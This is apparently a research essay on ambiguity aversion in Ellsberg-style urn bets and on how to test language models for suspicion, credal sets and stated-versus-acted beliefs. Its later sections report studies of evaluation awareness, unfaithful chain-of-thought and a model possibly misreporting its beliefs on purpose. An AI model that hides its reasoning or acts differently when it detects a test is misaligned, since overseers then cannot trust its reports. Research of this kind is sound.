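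Researchers could test a language model for complexity aversion by offering it a complicated lottery with known odds. The prompt could say that a public draw will pick a number from 0 to 100, that the urn will hold that many red balls out of 100, and that the model may bet on either colour. This bet wins half the time. A model that prefers a simple bet with a 0.49 chance of winning is avoiding complexity or has failed to calculate the odds. A model that takes the lottery but avoids the unknown urn has some other reason. If the aversion comes from the effort of calculating, it should fade when the model writes out its reasoning. Qwen3's near-unanimous preference for the known urn did not fade, though a one-ball bet needs little arithmetic.

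### Treating the colours as equally likely

Some experiments find little avoidance of unknown odds. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, replaced Ellsberg's single urn with decks of red, black and white cards. Subjects knew how many cards were red but not how the rest divided into black and white. The experimenters varied the share of red to find where subjects switched between betting on red and betting on black, and where they switched between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white".

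Someone averse to ambiguity will bet on red over black even when slightly fewer than a third of the cards are red, and will stay with "black or white" even when slightly more than a third are red. Someone who follows the principle of insufficient reason, which gives events equal probabilities when nothing suggests that one is likelier, would switch at exactly one third in both cases.

This principle predicted the choices much better than its rivals, including the maxmin rule, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. The experimenters had tried to remove suspicion by counting the cards into a shuffling machine in front of the subjects and having a subject turn over the winning card. They think this may partly explain the result. Their measure could also miss mild ambiguity aversion, because it counted a subject as following the principle if both switching points lay between 2/7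 and 3/8.

The principle doesn't give a unique answer for the two-ball bet. An agent that treats all mixes as equally likely gives a match a 0.67 chance. An agent that treats each ball as an independent fifty-fifty draw gives it a 0.5 chance, and so values the two urns equally. Jabarian and Lazarus's subjects may have reasoned the second way, which would explain why they did not pay more for the unknown urn, but not why they paid less.

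A language model that reasons "I know nothing about the mix, so I'll assume 50/50" should take the unknown urn once the known bet's chance of winning falls to 0.49. To find out which form of this reasoning the model uses, researchers could offer it a choice between a bet that two balls drawn from the unknown urn will match in color and a bet with a known 0.6 chance of winning. The model should choose the two-ball bet if it spreads its belief evenly over the possible mixes, and the known bet if it treats each ball as a separate coin toss.

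### Pessimists who doubt their own pessimism

Eliaz and Ortoleva (2011), in *A Variation on Ellsberg*, let the unknown mix of chips determine the prize as well as the chance of winning. A bag held 60 chips, 20 of them black and the other 40 red or green in unknown proportions. The known bet paid $20 if a black chip was drawn, and the ordinary unknown bet paid $20 if the chip matched the subject's choice of red or green. In a "double" bet, a subject who bet on red and won received as many dollars as there were red chips.

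Of 108 students, 80 gave consistent rankings, and 67 of these preferred the known bet to the ordinary unknown one. But 27 of the 67 (40 per cent) preferred the double bet to the known one, although they were told neither the prize nor the odds of the double bet. The share was the same among subjects who were averse to risk on a separate question. A strict habit of choosing stated odds would rule out preferring the double bet, so many people who avoid the unknown urn do not have that habit.

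A simple credal set can't produce it either. With *x* red chips, the double bet on red is worth *x*²/60 dollars on average, and the known bet $6.67. An agent whose worst case is exactly 15 red chips values the double bet at $3.75 and refuses it. Eliaz and Ortoleva show that a risk-neutral maxmin agent prefers the double bet only if every prior in its set is spread out enough for the average of *x*² to be at least 400. They call this "skeptical pessimism" because even the most pessimistic prior gives some probability to more favorable numbers of red chips.

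Suppose the agent's most pessimistic prior for red gives equal chances to 8 and 28 red chips. The average is 18, so the ordinary bet on red is worth $6, less than the known bet. The double bet is worth (8²/60 + 28²/60) / 2 = $7.07, more than the known bet, because the large prize when there are many red chips makes up for the low average.

An agent of this kind should also accept the two-ball bet, because spread-out beliefs raise the chance of a match. Skeptical pessimism therefore doesn't explain the avoidance that Jabarian and Lazarus found. One possible reason for the difference is that the advantage of an uneven mix is easy to see as a prize of up to $40, but takes some algebra to see as a chance of matching.

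The double bet tests whether a language model has the strict known-urn habit. If the model avoids the ordinary unknown bet but takes the double one, it isn't choosing stated odds by rule. If it refuses both, it might have the habit or a narrow credal set, and researchers would need the two-ball bet to tell these apart. Removing a ball from the known urn wouldn't make its two-ball bet slightly worse, because any uneven mix makes a match more likely. Researchers could instead pay a little more if the bet on the unknown urn wins.

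The table gives the choices each account predicts. The first two tests are against a plain known bet with a 0.49 chance of winning, and the last is against two balls from a 50/50 urn for a slightly smaller prize.

| Agent | One ball, unknown urn | One ball, urn filled by a stated lottery | Two balls, unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | Unknown | Lottery | Unknown |
| Maxmin rule over mixes from 0.4 to 0.6 | Known | Lottery | Unknown |
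| Skeptical pessimism | Known | Lottery | Unknown |
| Strong complexity aversion | Known | Known | Known |
| Known-urn habit | Known | Either, since both odds are stated | Known |
| Distrust of draws from the unknown urn | Known | Lottery | Known if the distrust is strong |

Distrust has to be strong in the last case because the two-ball bet is so favourable. An agent that thinks all mixes equally likely would prefer the known urn only if it put the chance of cheating above one in four.

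### Can ambiguity aversion do without monotonicity?

Defenders of ambiguity aversion can give up monotonicity. Kuzmics and colleagues list four models that do so, by Seo, Saito, Bommier, and Ke and Zhang. In all but Bommier's, the value of randomising can depend on when the uncertainty resolves. An agent might then think the order of two free draws gives little protection, and could reasonably bet on white after a mixed result.

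These models don't account for the coin experiment. Kuzmics and colleagues told subjects that the coin would be tossed after the balls were drawn. A toss in that order also gives full protection in models where timing matters. Yet 37 per cent of subjects bet on white, and 23 per cent did so after the videos.

Another defence defines a state of the world by the colours of the balls drawn rather than by the mix. The unknown urn is then no longer at least as good in every state, because it loses whenever the two balls differ in colour. A credal set over pairs of colours could include distributions on which the balls usually differ. A sharp prior could also make differing colours likely, and Jabarian and Lazarus accept that someone convinced that two balls from the unknown urn never match would be consistent in avoiding it.

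Such beliefs conflict with the description of the experiment, in which both balls come from one fixed mix. Kuzmics and colleagues show that an agent will not bet on white after both mixed results in their task if it treats the order of draws from the unknown urn as irrelevant and thinks red is more likely than white in the known urn. An agent that trusts the description has to accept both conditions. One that suspects somebody of switching balls between draws can reject the first, so distrust of the draw remains a possible explanation.

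Defenders can also say that people made mistakes, and that the theory describes what they would choose on reflection. The videos give this some support. When the coin bet was on offer, watching both videos lowered the share choosing white from 37 to 23 per cent (p = 0.057). When it wasn't, so that choosing white was compatible with ambiguity aversion, watching both raised the share from 45 to 58 per cent (p = 0.142). Neither change is conclusive, but both are in the direction that a monotone theory of ambiguity aversion predicts for people who have thought the problem through. Expected utility predicts that nobody will choose white in either case.

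## Do repeated draws separate the readings?

Repeated draws can separate the readings, and one draw may be enough if the agent has bet on it. An experimenter lets the agent bet on the unknown urn, shows it the ball, puts the ball back and offers the same bet again. An agent with a fixed pessimistic prior, one with a credal set and one that suspects cheating each learn something different from what they see.

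### Three agents and the same balls

Suppose each agent bets on red at every draw. The agent with the fixed pessimistic prior expects one red ball in four, but holds this view weakly, as if it had already seen one red ball and three black ones. Statisticians call such a belief a Beta(1,3) distribution. The agent's chance of red is then

(1 + red balls seen) / (4 + draws seen).

The agent's probability that the next ball is red starts at 0.25 and reaches 6/14, or 0.43, after five red and five black balls. The agent still prefers to bet on black, and will prefer red only once it has seen at least three more red balls than black ones.

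For the credal set, we can use a model that Walley proposed in 1996 for predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, sets out the arithmetic. The set contains priors that expect anything from almost no red to almost all red, and a number *s* fixes how firmly each prior holds its view. After *n* draws, *a* of them red, the chance of red runs from

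*a* / (*n* + *s*) to (*a* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*).

The agent in effect adds *s* imaginary balls to the ones it has seen. It counts them all as black in the worst case for a red bet, and all as red in the worst case for a black bet.

The suspicious agent follows the cheating model described earlier. It assigns a probability of 0.1 to somebody making all its bets lose and is otherwise sure that the urn is half red, so its probability of winning starts at 0.45. A win rules out this cheating and raises the probability to 0.5. After a loss, the agent reasons as follows.

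1. A loss had a chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.
2. Cheating accounts for 0.1 of that, so the chance of a cheat is now 0.1 / 0.55 = 0.18.
3. The next bet wins with a chance of 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41.

The table follows the three agents through the same draws, with *s* at 2.

| Balls seen | Fixed pessimistic prior, chance of red | Credal set, chance of red | Suspicious agent, chance of winning on either colour |
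|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 0.45 |
| One red (a win) | 0.40 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One black (a loss) | 0.20 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Five red, five black | 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 49 red, 49 black | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.50 |

### What one win changes

Each agent can now choose between the unknown urn and a known bet with a 0.49 chance of winning. After a single win on red, the suspicious agent becomes willing to bet on either colour in the unknown urn. The maxmin agent's lowest probability is one third for red and zero for black, so it still declines to bet on either colour there. The agent with the fixed prior bets on black in the unknown urn, as it would have before the draw.

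This comparison makes the test look easier than it is, because the suspicious agent starts at 0.45 for each colour and Walley's agent starts at zero. A fairer comparison uses the maxmin agent that made the same bets as the suspicious one before any draws. Its set contains every mixture that puts weight 0.9 on an evenly filled urn and 0.1 on any other belief about the mix. Suppose it updates each of these priors by Bayes' rule after one red ball is drawn.

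1. The worst case for a bet on black puts the spare weight on an urn with only red balls. The red ball makes that urn likelier, raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.18, so the lowest chance of black falls to 0.41.
2. The worst case for a bet on red puts the spare weight on an urn with about 24 red balls in 100. The lowest chance of red is then 0.487.

This agent would also decline the red bet, but by a margin too small for any experiment to detect. The difference shows up in the black bet, which the suspicious agent now values at 0.50 and the maxmin agent at 0.41. An experimenter who repeats only the bet that has just won could therefore miss the difference.

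The sum of the matching probabilities for the two colours gives a clearer signal. The suspicious agent's sum starts at 0.9, rises to 1 after a win and falls to 0.82 after a loss. After one ball of either colour, the sum is about 0.90 for the matched maxmin agent and one third for Walley's agent. If a credal set treats red and black alike, the sum should not depend on whether the ball won the agent money. So if the sum does depend on that, the agent is probably suspicious.

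The agent must have something at stake when it sees the ball. A cheat who wants bets to lose has no reason to interfere with a draw nobody has bet on, so the suspicious agent could watch a hundred such draws and still value its next bet at 0.45. The credal agent learns as much from watching as from betting. Ellsberg imagined a sample of one red and one black ball, with no bets on the draws, and it hardly changed people's choices. After that sample, Walley's agent would give red a range from 0.25 to 0.75, so both agents would have kept avoiding the urn.

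The prediction also depends on what the agent suspects. If it fears that the filler left out its colour beforehand, one ball of that colour reassures it, whether or not it had bet. One win does little to reassure an agent that fears a subtler cheat. Suppose it thinks the draw is equally likely to be fair or rigged to give it a 0.4 chance of winning. Its estimated chance of winning also starts at 0.45, but rises only to 0.456 after one win. After 49 wins in 98 bets it reaches 0.488, slightly below the credal agent's figure. An agent that expects a swindler to let it win a few small bets before a large one would not find an early win reassuring at all.

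### Draws that stop helping

The agents' early choices are the most useful evidence for telling them apart. After 98 evenly split draws, all three agents' probabilities are within about 0.01 of one half, and an experimenter could no longer distinguish them by their choices. This convergence is what Grau-Moya and colleagues mean when they describe learning as reducing ambiguity to risk.

How early this happens depends on *s*. With evenly split draws, the lowest chance of red reaches 0.49 after 49 × *s* draws, so an agent with *s* at 2 needs 98 draws and one with *s* at 10 needs 490. Researchers usually set *s* to 2, but *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that this choice is controversial and concludes that it makes the model learn too fast when some outcome has never occurred. With *s* at 2, ten black balls in a row would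 lower the highest chance of red to 0.17. Bernard points out that an agent whose *s* has no upper limit never learns anything.

The simplest set that is too wide contains, for each possible mix, a prior that gives that mix probability 1. A red ball rules out the urn with no red balls, and a black ball rules out the urn with no black ones. The other priors never change, however many balls are drawn. One of them gives probability 1 to one red ball in 100, so the lowest chance of red stays at 0.01 after the first red draw. A maxmin agent with this set would refuse a 0.49 bet on the unknown urn even after a million evenly split draws.

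Even a set that starts at 0.45 to 0.55 can widen with experience. *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* studies agents that put part of their weight on an ordinary prior and hold the rest back, and finds that under three common updating rules their ambiguity grows with more data. The arithmetic is similar to that of the suspicious agent's loss. Suppose a pessimistic agent holds back a weight of 0.1 and lets it follow any pattern of colours, with no fixed mix. Whatever ball is drawn, some pattern gave it probability 1, while the ordinary prior gave it only one half. The share held back therefore grows to 0.18 after one ball and 0.99 after ten. A win and a loss affect this agent in the same way, so the test of the summed matching probabilities still separates it from a suspicious one.

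An agent can also fail to learn from draws because it doubts the reports of them. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) proved in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that Walley's agent learns nothing if every report has some chance of being wrong, however small. Their example is a medical test with occasional false results, but the argument also applies to urns. If reports are perfect, one report of a red ball rules out an urn with no red balls and weakens the priors close to it. If one report in a million is wrong, an urn with no red balls can also produce a report of red. However many reports arrive, some priors remain nearly certain of such an urn, and the chance of red can still be anywhere between 0 and 1. An error rate that small would hardly affect an agent with a single prior. Piatti and colleagues take the result as strong evidence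 against starting from such weak beliefs in real statistical problems.

A language model is in this position whenever a prompt tells it which balls came out. If a report of a win doesn't change the model's choice, the model may have a credal set, or it may be suspicious and not believe the report. The public lottery suggested for the sealed urn would make disbelief a less likely explanation if the model could look up each result.

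### Turning down free information

An agent with a sharp prior never expects to do worse by receiving free information, provided that receiving it changes nothing else, because it can always ignore the information. A credal agent may expect to do worse. Suppose a maxmin agent's probabilities for drawing red from the unknown urn range from 0.4 to 0.6. It holds a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the known urn is red, and it can sell the ticket for $45 until somebody reveals the ball. The ticket is worth $50 to the agent, so the agent keeps it. A helper now draws one ball from each urn and offers to say whether their colours match.

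1. If they match, the known ball is red exactly when the unknown one is. The chance of red on the ticket now runs from 0.4 to 0.6.
2. If they differ, the known ball is red exactly when the unknown one is black. The chance again runs from 0.4 to 0.6.
3. Either way, the ticket's lowest expected payoff is $40, and the agent sells it for $45.

The agent can foresee that listening will leave it with $45 instead of a $50 ticket, so it would pay up to $5 not to hear the helper's message. An agent with a sharp prior of 0.4 on red would gain from the same message. It would sell the ticket for $45 if the colours matched and keep it, then worth $60, if they differed, for an average of $52.50.

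The problem arises because the agent expects to abandon a plan that it now thinks best. If it could commit to keeping the ticket, the message would not harm it. Raiffa's coin bet can cause the same problem. If a maxmin agent accepts that bet, sees the coin and can still switch to the known bet, it will switch, even though by its earlier standard it would have been better off not seeing the coin.

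A credal agent does not refuse all information either. Suppose Walley's agent can see two balls from the unknown urn before it chooses between that urn and a known 0.49 bet. If the balls match, it will bet on their colour, and if they differ, it will take the known bet. This plan has at least a 0.495 chance of winning for every possible mix, so the agent should welcome the draws.

A suspicious agent has a different reason to refuse the information, which is that it may not trust whoever supplies it. Suppose it trusts a sealed urn, thinks all mixes equally likely and values a bet at 0.5. A helper must break the seal to show it a ball. If the helper is honest, seeing one ball raises the agent's probability for that colour to about two thirds. If the agent thinks there is a probability *e* that the helper will use the opportunity to make its bet lose, its probability of winning is (1 − *e*)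 × 2/3. This is below 0.5 when *e* is more than a quarter, so the agent then does better to leave the urn shut.

An experimenter can separate the two motives by changing how the information arrives. A recording of draws made before the urn was sealed gives nobody access to the urn, so it should remove the suspicious agent's objection. The credal agent in the example objects to the message's effect on its own estimates, so it should refuse the message even from somebody it trusts completely.

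### What people do with draws

Draws change both people's estimates of the colours and their attitude to ambiguity, so a changed choice may come from either. *The Effect of Learning on Ambiguity Attitudes* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that separates attitudes from probabilities and splits the attitudes into two components. The indices *a* and *b* do this for the agents described here. As draws shrink a credal set of the kind used to explain those indices, *a* should fall, and *b* should fall in proportion if the agent gives the worst case as much weight as before. A suspicious agent's *a* and *b* should both drop to zero after a win and rise after a loss.

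Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Shunning uncertainty*, tested whether people see that an unknown urn offers a chance to learn. Students in Tilburg chose between a bag with five red and five black chips and a bag with ten chips of unknown colours. They filled both bags themselves from a box with equal numbers of each colour, blindfolded for the unknown one, so they had little reason to suspect anybody. A correct bet on a colour paid €10.

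In the first experiment, some students bet once and others bet twice on the bag they had chosen. Those who bet twice saw the first chip, which went back into the bag, and could then bet on a different colour. In the unknown bag, betting on the colour just seen wins 54.5 per cent of the time. Students could learn more in a version with four chips in each bag.

| Task | Students | Average winnings, known bag | Average winnings, unknown bag | Share choosing the unknown bag |
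|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, ten chips | 31 | €5 | €5 | 23% |
| Two bets, ten chips | 33 | €10 | €10.45 | 39% |
| Two bets, four chips | 35 | €10 | €11.20 | 29% |

Only 34 per cent of the students who bet twice took the better bag, significantly fewer than half (p = 0.010). A credal set could produce this refusal. A maxmin agent that ignored how the bag was filled, allowed a share of red from 0.4 to 0.6 and bet on red first would win 0.4 + 0.52 = 0.92 times on average in the worst case, against once from the known bag. But a student who thought through the filling procedure had no reason to use a wide set, since the procedure made both colours equally likely.

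In the second experiment, no one had to make a first bet in ignorance. All 47 students drew one chip from each bag, put it back and said which colour they thought was in the majority. They then chose a bag for a single bet, and only 17 took the unknown one. Of the 35 who had correctly named the colour they drew as the likely majority, 23 still bet on the known bag, which gave them a 50 per cent chance of winning instead of 54.5 per cent.

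Many of them said that one chip was weak evidence. Others reasoned that a red chip proved the unknown bag held at least one red chip, while the known bag certainly held five. This reasoning matches the set with one prior for each possible mix. With ten chips, that set's lowest chance of red is 0.1 after the first red chip and stays there however many more chips are drawn. The second kind of answer is the experiment's closest thing to direct evidence of worst-case reasoning, although people who explain a choice afterwards may not be describing how they made it.

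In the fourth experiment, the known bag held one red and one black marble, and the unknown bag held either two red or two black, so one draw revealed its contents. A student who bet on the unknown bag and lost would be sure to win the second bet. That bag therefore guaranteed at least one prize in two bets, while the known bag gave one on average. Even a maxmin agent has no reason to prefer the known bag, and 24 of 32 students chose the unknown one. When the same students then faced the two-bet task with four chips, only 10 chose the unknown bag. Most did not see the value of a draw that removed only some of the uncertainty, though they could use one that removed all of it.

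None of this looks like a wish to avoid information. In the third experiment, 43 students could bet on a four-marble bag for €20, or see one marble first and bet for a smaller prize. Seeing a marble raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 62 per cent, so the two options pay the same on average when the smaller prize is €16.20. To see a marble first, the students would accept a prize as low as €14.08 on average. Fifteen of them would accept an average of €9.07, which is too little even if the marble guaranteed a win. People paid too much for a draw when the experimenters asked them to price it, but neglected it when it came with the unknown bag.

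People's mistakes about chance also complicate the test of one win. Of the 23 students who chose the unknown bag for two bets in the first experiment, 9 then bet against what the first chip had shown. Four of the 12 who had won switched colours, apparently because they thought the same colour was now less likely to come up. Someone who makes this mistake will look suspicious of red after winning on it, even if they don't suspect a cheat. Asking about both colours helps here too, because this person should prefer black after a win on red, while a suspicious agent that is sure the urn is even should value the two colours equally.

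## Can an AI system's suspicion be measured directly?

Researchers can measure parts of an AI system's suspicion by asking a language model how likely it thinks cheating is, reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and examining its internal activations while it processes the question. This evidence matters because a suspicious agent and a maxmin agent can make the same bets for different reasons. The table shows what each explanation would look like in a model that avoids the unknown urn for both colours.

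| Reading | Stated chances | Written reasoning | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Even chance of red, lower chance of winning on either colour, sizeable chance of rigging | Asks who filled the urn and what he gains | A signal of distrust that rises when the filler gains from the model's losses |
| Credal set with maxmin rule | A range, or an even chance if it must give one number; little chance of rigging | Considers the worst mix for each colour and blames nobody | No established sign |
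| Known-urn habit | Even chance of red and of winning, little chance of rigging | Calculates little, or remarks that known odds are safer | A response to stated odds or the word "known", whoever filled the urn |

### Asking for the chances

An experimenter could put four questions to the model, each in its own conversation:

1. What is the chance that a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red?
2. You have bet on red from the unknown urn. What is the chance that you win?
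3. You have bet on black from the unknown urn. What is the chance that you win?
4. What is the chance that somebody has arranged the urn or the draw to make your bet lose?

The experimenter would find the matching probabilities in separate conversations, because a question about rigging could put the idea into the model's context. Asking people about their beliefs can likewise change what they do next. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a model, unlike a person, can report its belief in one conversation and make its choice in another, so neither answer affects the other.

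Suppose the matching probability is 0.4 for each colour. A suspicious agent that fears interference after the bet might answer 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. These answers are consistent, because a 0.2 chance of rigging lowers a 0.5 chance of winning to (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. If a model instead puts the chance of rigging at 0.04, its chance of winning falls only to 0.48. Suspicion then explains a fifth of the gap between 0.5 and 0.4, and something else must explain the rest.

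*The Confidence Game* (2026) tried a calculation of this kind in another setting. The experimenters told a language model its true probability of being right on each task and let it choose how confident to appear to a user, who decided whether to delegate the task. Where the theory predicted that the model would always claim high confidence on hard tasks, it did so only 72 per cent of the time. The model's stated expectations were too pessimistic about how likely the user was to delegate and how secure its own reputation would be later. When the experimenters put these expectations into the theory's decision rule, along with the user's actual current decision, the rule predicted a jump in exaggeration of 0.17, close to the measured 0.16. So a model's stated pessimism about another party can help to predict its behaviour, and an urn experiment could use the model's stated chance of rigging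 in the same way.

Asking about a credal set is harder. A maxmin agent asked for the probability of red as a single number may say 0.5, since nothing favours either colour. If asked for a range, it may say 0.4 to 0.6, but an agent with a sharp prior may give the same answer if it takes the question to be about the proportion of red balls in the urn. That agent can think the urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls and still give red a probability of exactly 0.5. The experimenter would have to ask for the range of probabilities on which the model would be willing to act, and few people could answer that question about themselves.

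Chances of red and black that don't add up to 1 are not a reliable sign of a credal set either. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of bets that would make a sure profit from a model's inconsistent forecasts. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions about a stock on each of 100 stock-days, and the average profit was about 0.2 per cent of the amount staked. On 6 stock-days the profit reached 1 per cent, which is more than rounding could have produced, and presumably the model was not guarding against the worst case. Inconsistency on this scale could explain chances that add up to 0.99, but hardly 0.8. If red and black were each given a chance of 0.4, somebody who could buy a $100 ticket on each for $40 would make a sure $20 on an outlay of $80, or 25 per cent.

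### Do models bet on the chances they state?

We can infer a model's bets from its answers to the four questions only if it bets in line with those answers. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the chances of real events and, separately, how they would bet $100 at prediction-market odds. As a warm-up, the researchers offered bets on a fair coin at plainly wrong odds, and six of the seven models always backed the right side. On the real events, no model bet in the direction of its stated belief more than 79 per cent of the time, and some did so less than half the time.

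Even if the models learned something from the market price, as Morris's bettors learn from an offer, that should not have reversed their bets. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the market gives it 0.6, "yes" is still a good bet at any probability between the two. The models also bet in much the same direction whether the prompt told them to maximise money or its logarithm, so their bets weren't simply random and followed something other than their stated beliefs.

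In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of up to 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, a game with hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They then estimated one hidden number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. This worked well for the most capable models. A single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the number estimated from all the other answers. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are old by now, and stronger ones seem to do better.

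A bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's chance is above one third. Weaker models often needed a higher belief than this to accept a bet, but not to make an equivalent decision described in another way. A suspicious agent would behave like this. If it gives a chance of 0.2 to somebody making any bet lose, it needs a belief of 0.33 / 0.8 = 0.42 in the event before it accepts. Risk aversion could have the same effect, as Smolin and Wilder note, and so could a credal set. The difference between the two descriptions largely vanished in the strongest models.

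An agent with a credal set has a lowest and a highest chance for each event, so two numbers might predict its choices better than one. Smolin and Wilder tried a model with two hidden numbers and found no detectable improvement. This counts against credal sets whose width varies among cases with the same best estimate, but not against sets whose width depends only on the best estimate, because one number then determines both ends. Every bet paid if the event happened, so the study had no equivalent of the colour swap.

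*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tested models' beliefs without assuming anything about what a model wants. If a stated probability sums up what a model knows about a patient, then also learning the model's diagnosis should not help to predict whether the patient is ill. The diagnosis did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. It reduced prediction error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 5 or 6 per cent for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek R1. The paper also warns that a model could pass such tests while deliberately misreporting its belief. That is a particular problem for measuring suspicion, because a model that distrusts whoever wrote the prompt may have a reason not to say so.

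### Beliefs that move with the stakes

A suspicious agent changes its belief about the ball when it bets on the draw, but small models also change the beliefs they state when given a decision, even in cases where nobody could be cheating. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models descriptions of real cases, such as a student who might drop out, and asked for the chance of the event. In a new conversation, they repeated the evidence, added a decision to make and said how bad a mistake would be. When the models answered without reasoning first, the stated chance moved by between 0.16 and 0.24, after allowing for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the chance stated in the same reply.

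A shift that large would hide the gap between 0.5 and 0.4 that an urn experiment is meant to detect. But the researchers measured only the size of the shift, and a test for suspicion also needs its direction. A suspicious model that gives red a chance of 0.5 before any bet should lower it to 0.4 when red pays and raise it to 0.6 when black pays. A model merely confused by payoffs might move the same way both times, or at random. Asking the same questions about an urn filled by a public lottery would show how much of the shift has nothing to do with who filled the urn.

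Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues also trained the models to keep their original belief when payoffs appeared, which cut the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. This training makes sense when nobody can influence the event. But if its effect carried over to urns, a model might still state an even chance of winning when whoever filled the urn really was cheating. An experimenter who compared its answers to the first two questions would then find no suspicion.

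Part of any mismatch between a model's stated chance and its bet may arise because they come from separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model might therefore reason its way to distrust in the conversation about the bet but not in the one about the chances.

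An experimenter can keep the model's answers from influencing each other by letting it reason about the urn once, without committing to a number, and then copying that reasoning into several new conversations. The experimenter asks for a bet in one conversation, the chance of winning in another, and the chance of rigging in a third, so all three answers follow from the same reasoning. Repeating this with many samples of reasoning would show whether those that lead the model to report a high chance of rigging also lead it to choose the known urn.

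### Reading the reasoning

Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions rigging, tricks or traps can be a misleading way to measure suspicion. *Sparks of Rationality* offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20 and $30, and the model's reasoning repeatedly mentioned that the user might be testing it. With a vector for anger added to the model's internal activations, its reasoning raised the possibility that the $30 was a trap, though nobody stood to gain from tricking it. The model took the $30 both times, so a count would have recorded suspicion that had no effect on the choice.

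Comparing the count across payment schemes is more useful. If the model mentions cheating in 5 per cent of its replies when the person filling the urn earns a flat fee and in 40 per cent when he keeps whatever the model loses, the mentions depend on his motive. Sorting the model's remarks by type also helps. "The urn might contain no red balls" fits every explanation, because it describes a possible mix without giving a motive. "He would have put in fewer red balls because I am betting on red" fits suspicion. A remark that most people avoid ambiguity suggests that the model recognises the puzzle.

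A model's written reasoning can also leave out what produced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. If distrust of whoever filled the urn affects answers the way a hint does, a model's failure to mention cheating is weak evidence that it isn't suspicious. A habit of choosing the urn with known odds would be even easier to miss, since the model could justify the choice with a respectable argument about worst cases.

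*Behavioral Economics of AI* asks models for a structured reply. If a model fills in its choice before its explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the choice, because a language model produces text from beginning to end. Telling the models to act as rational investors changed their choices, the confidence they reported, and whether they called their reasoning intuitive or analytical, which suggests that these reports carry some information. But if the choice comes first, the reports still describe a choice the model has already written down.

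An experimenter can test whether a suspicious remark affects a model's choice by deleting the remark from its reasoning. For example, a model might write "the urn could be rigged against me" and then take the known urn. The experimenter cuts the reasoning off just after that sentence and has the model finish its answer a hundred times with the sentence and a hundred times without it. If the model takes the known urn 90 times with the sentence and 50 times without it, the sentence affected the choice in that piece of reasoning. If the two counts are about equal, the remark may have played no part in the choice, or the rest of the text may already have conveyed the same suspicion.

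### A test is not a trap

A model may believe it is being tested without believing that the tester wants it to lose. Researchers call the first belief evaluation awareness and have measured it in several ways. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from evaluations and from ordinary use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people. The score is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5.

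Some models recognise the purpose of a test as well. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and often understood their exact purpose. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also reported evaluation awareness in their own models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), these reports use different measures, some of what a model represents internally and others of what it says or does, so their figures are not comparable.

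None of this shows that models suspect an opponent. A model that recognises Ellsberg's puzzle may recall either of its well-known answers, so awareness of a test could raise or lower avoidance of the unknown urn. That awareness might also make a model less suspicious, since a researcher who hands out imaginary dollars loses nothing when the model wins.

No published urn experiment appears to have measured whether a model believes that the tester wants it to lose. Researchers could vary this belief separately from the model's belief that it is being tested. To suggest a test without an opponent, a prompt could describe a psychology study in which an assistant on a flat fee fills the urn. Another prompt could describe a fairground stall whose owner pays the prizes out of his own pocket, which suggests an opponent but no test. If avoidance rises at the stall but not in the study, that points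 to suspicion. The model may well take the fairground story for a test too, so after the choice the experimenter should ask it, in a copy of the conversation, whether it thought it was being tested and whether it thought somebody wanted it to lose.

### Evidence from inside the network

Written answers can conceal suspicion, so researchers may want to look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect activations for two kinds of text and find the weighted sum that best separates them. They then check whether the same weights separate new texts.

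*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained such probes on six models, and at the best layer of each, the probe separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect evaluations better across the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Finding a difference in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe may also respond to the recognisable format that evaluation prompts tend to have, such as multiple-choice options.

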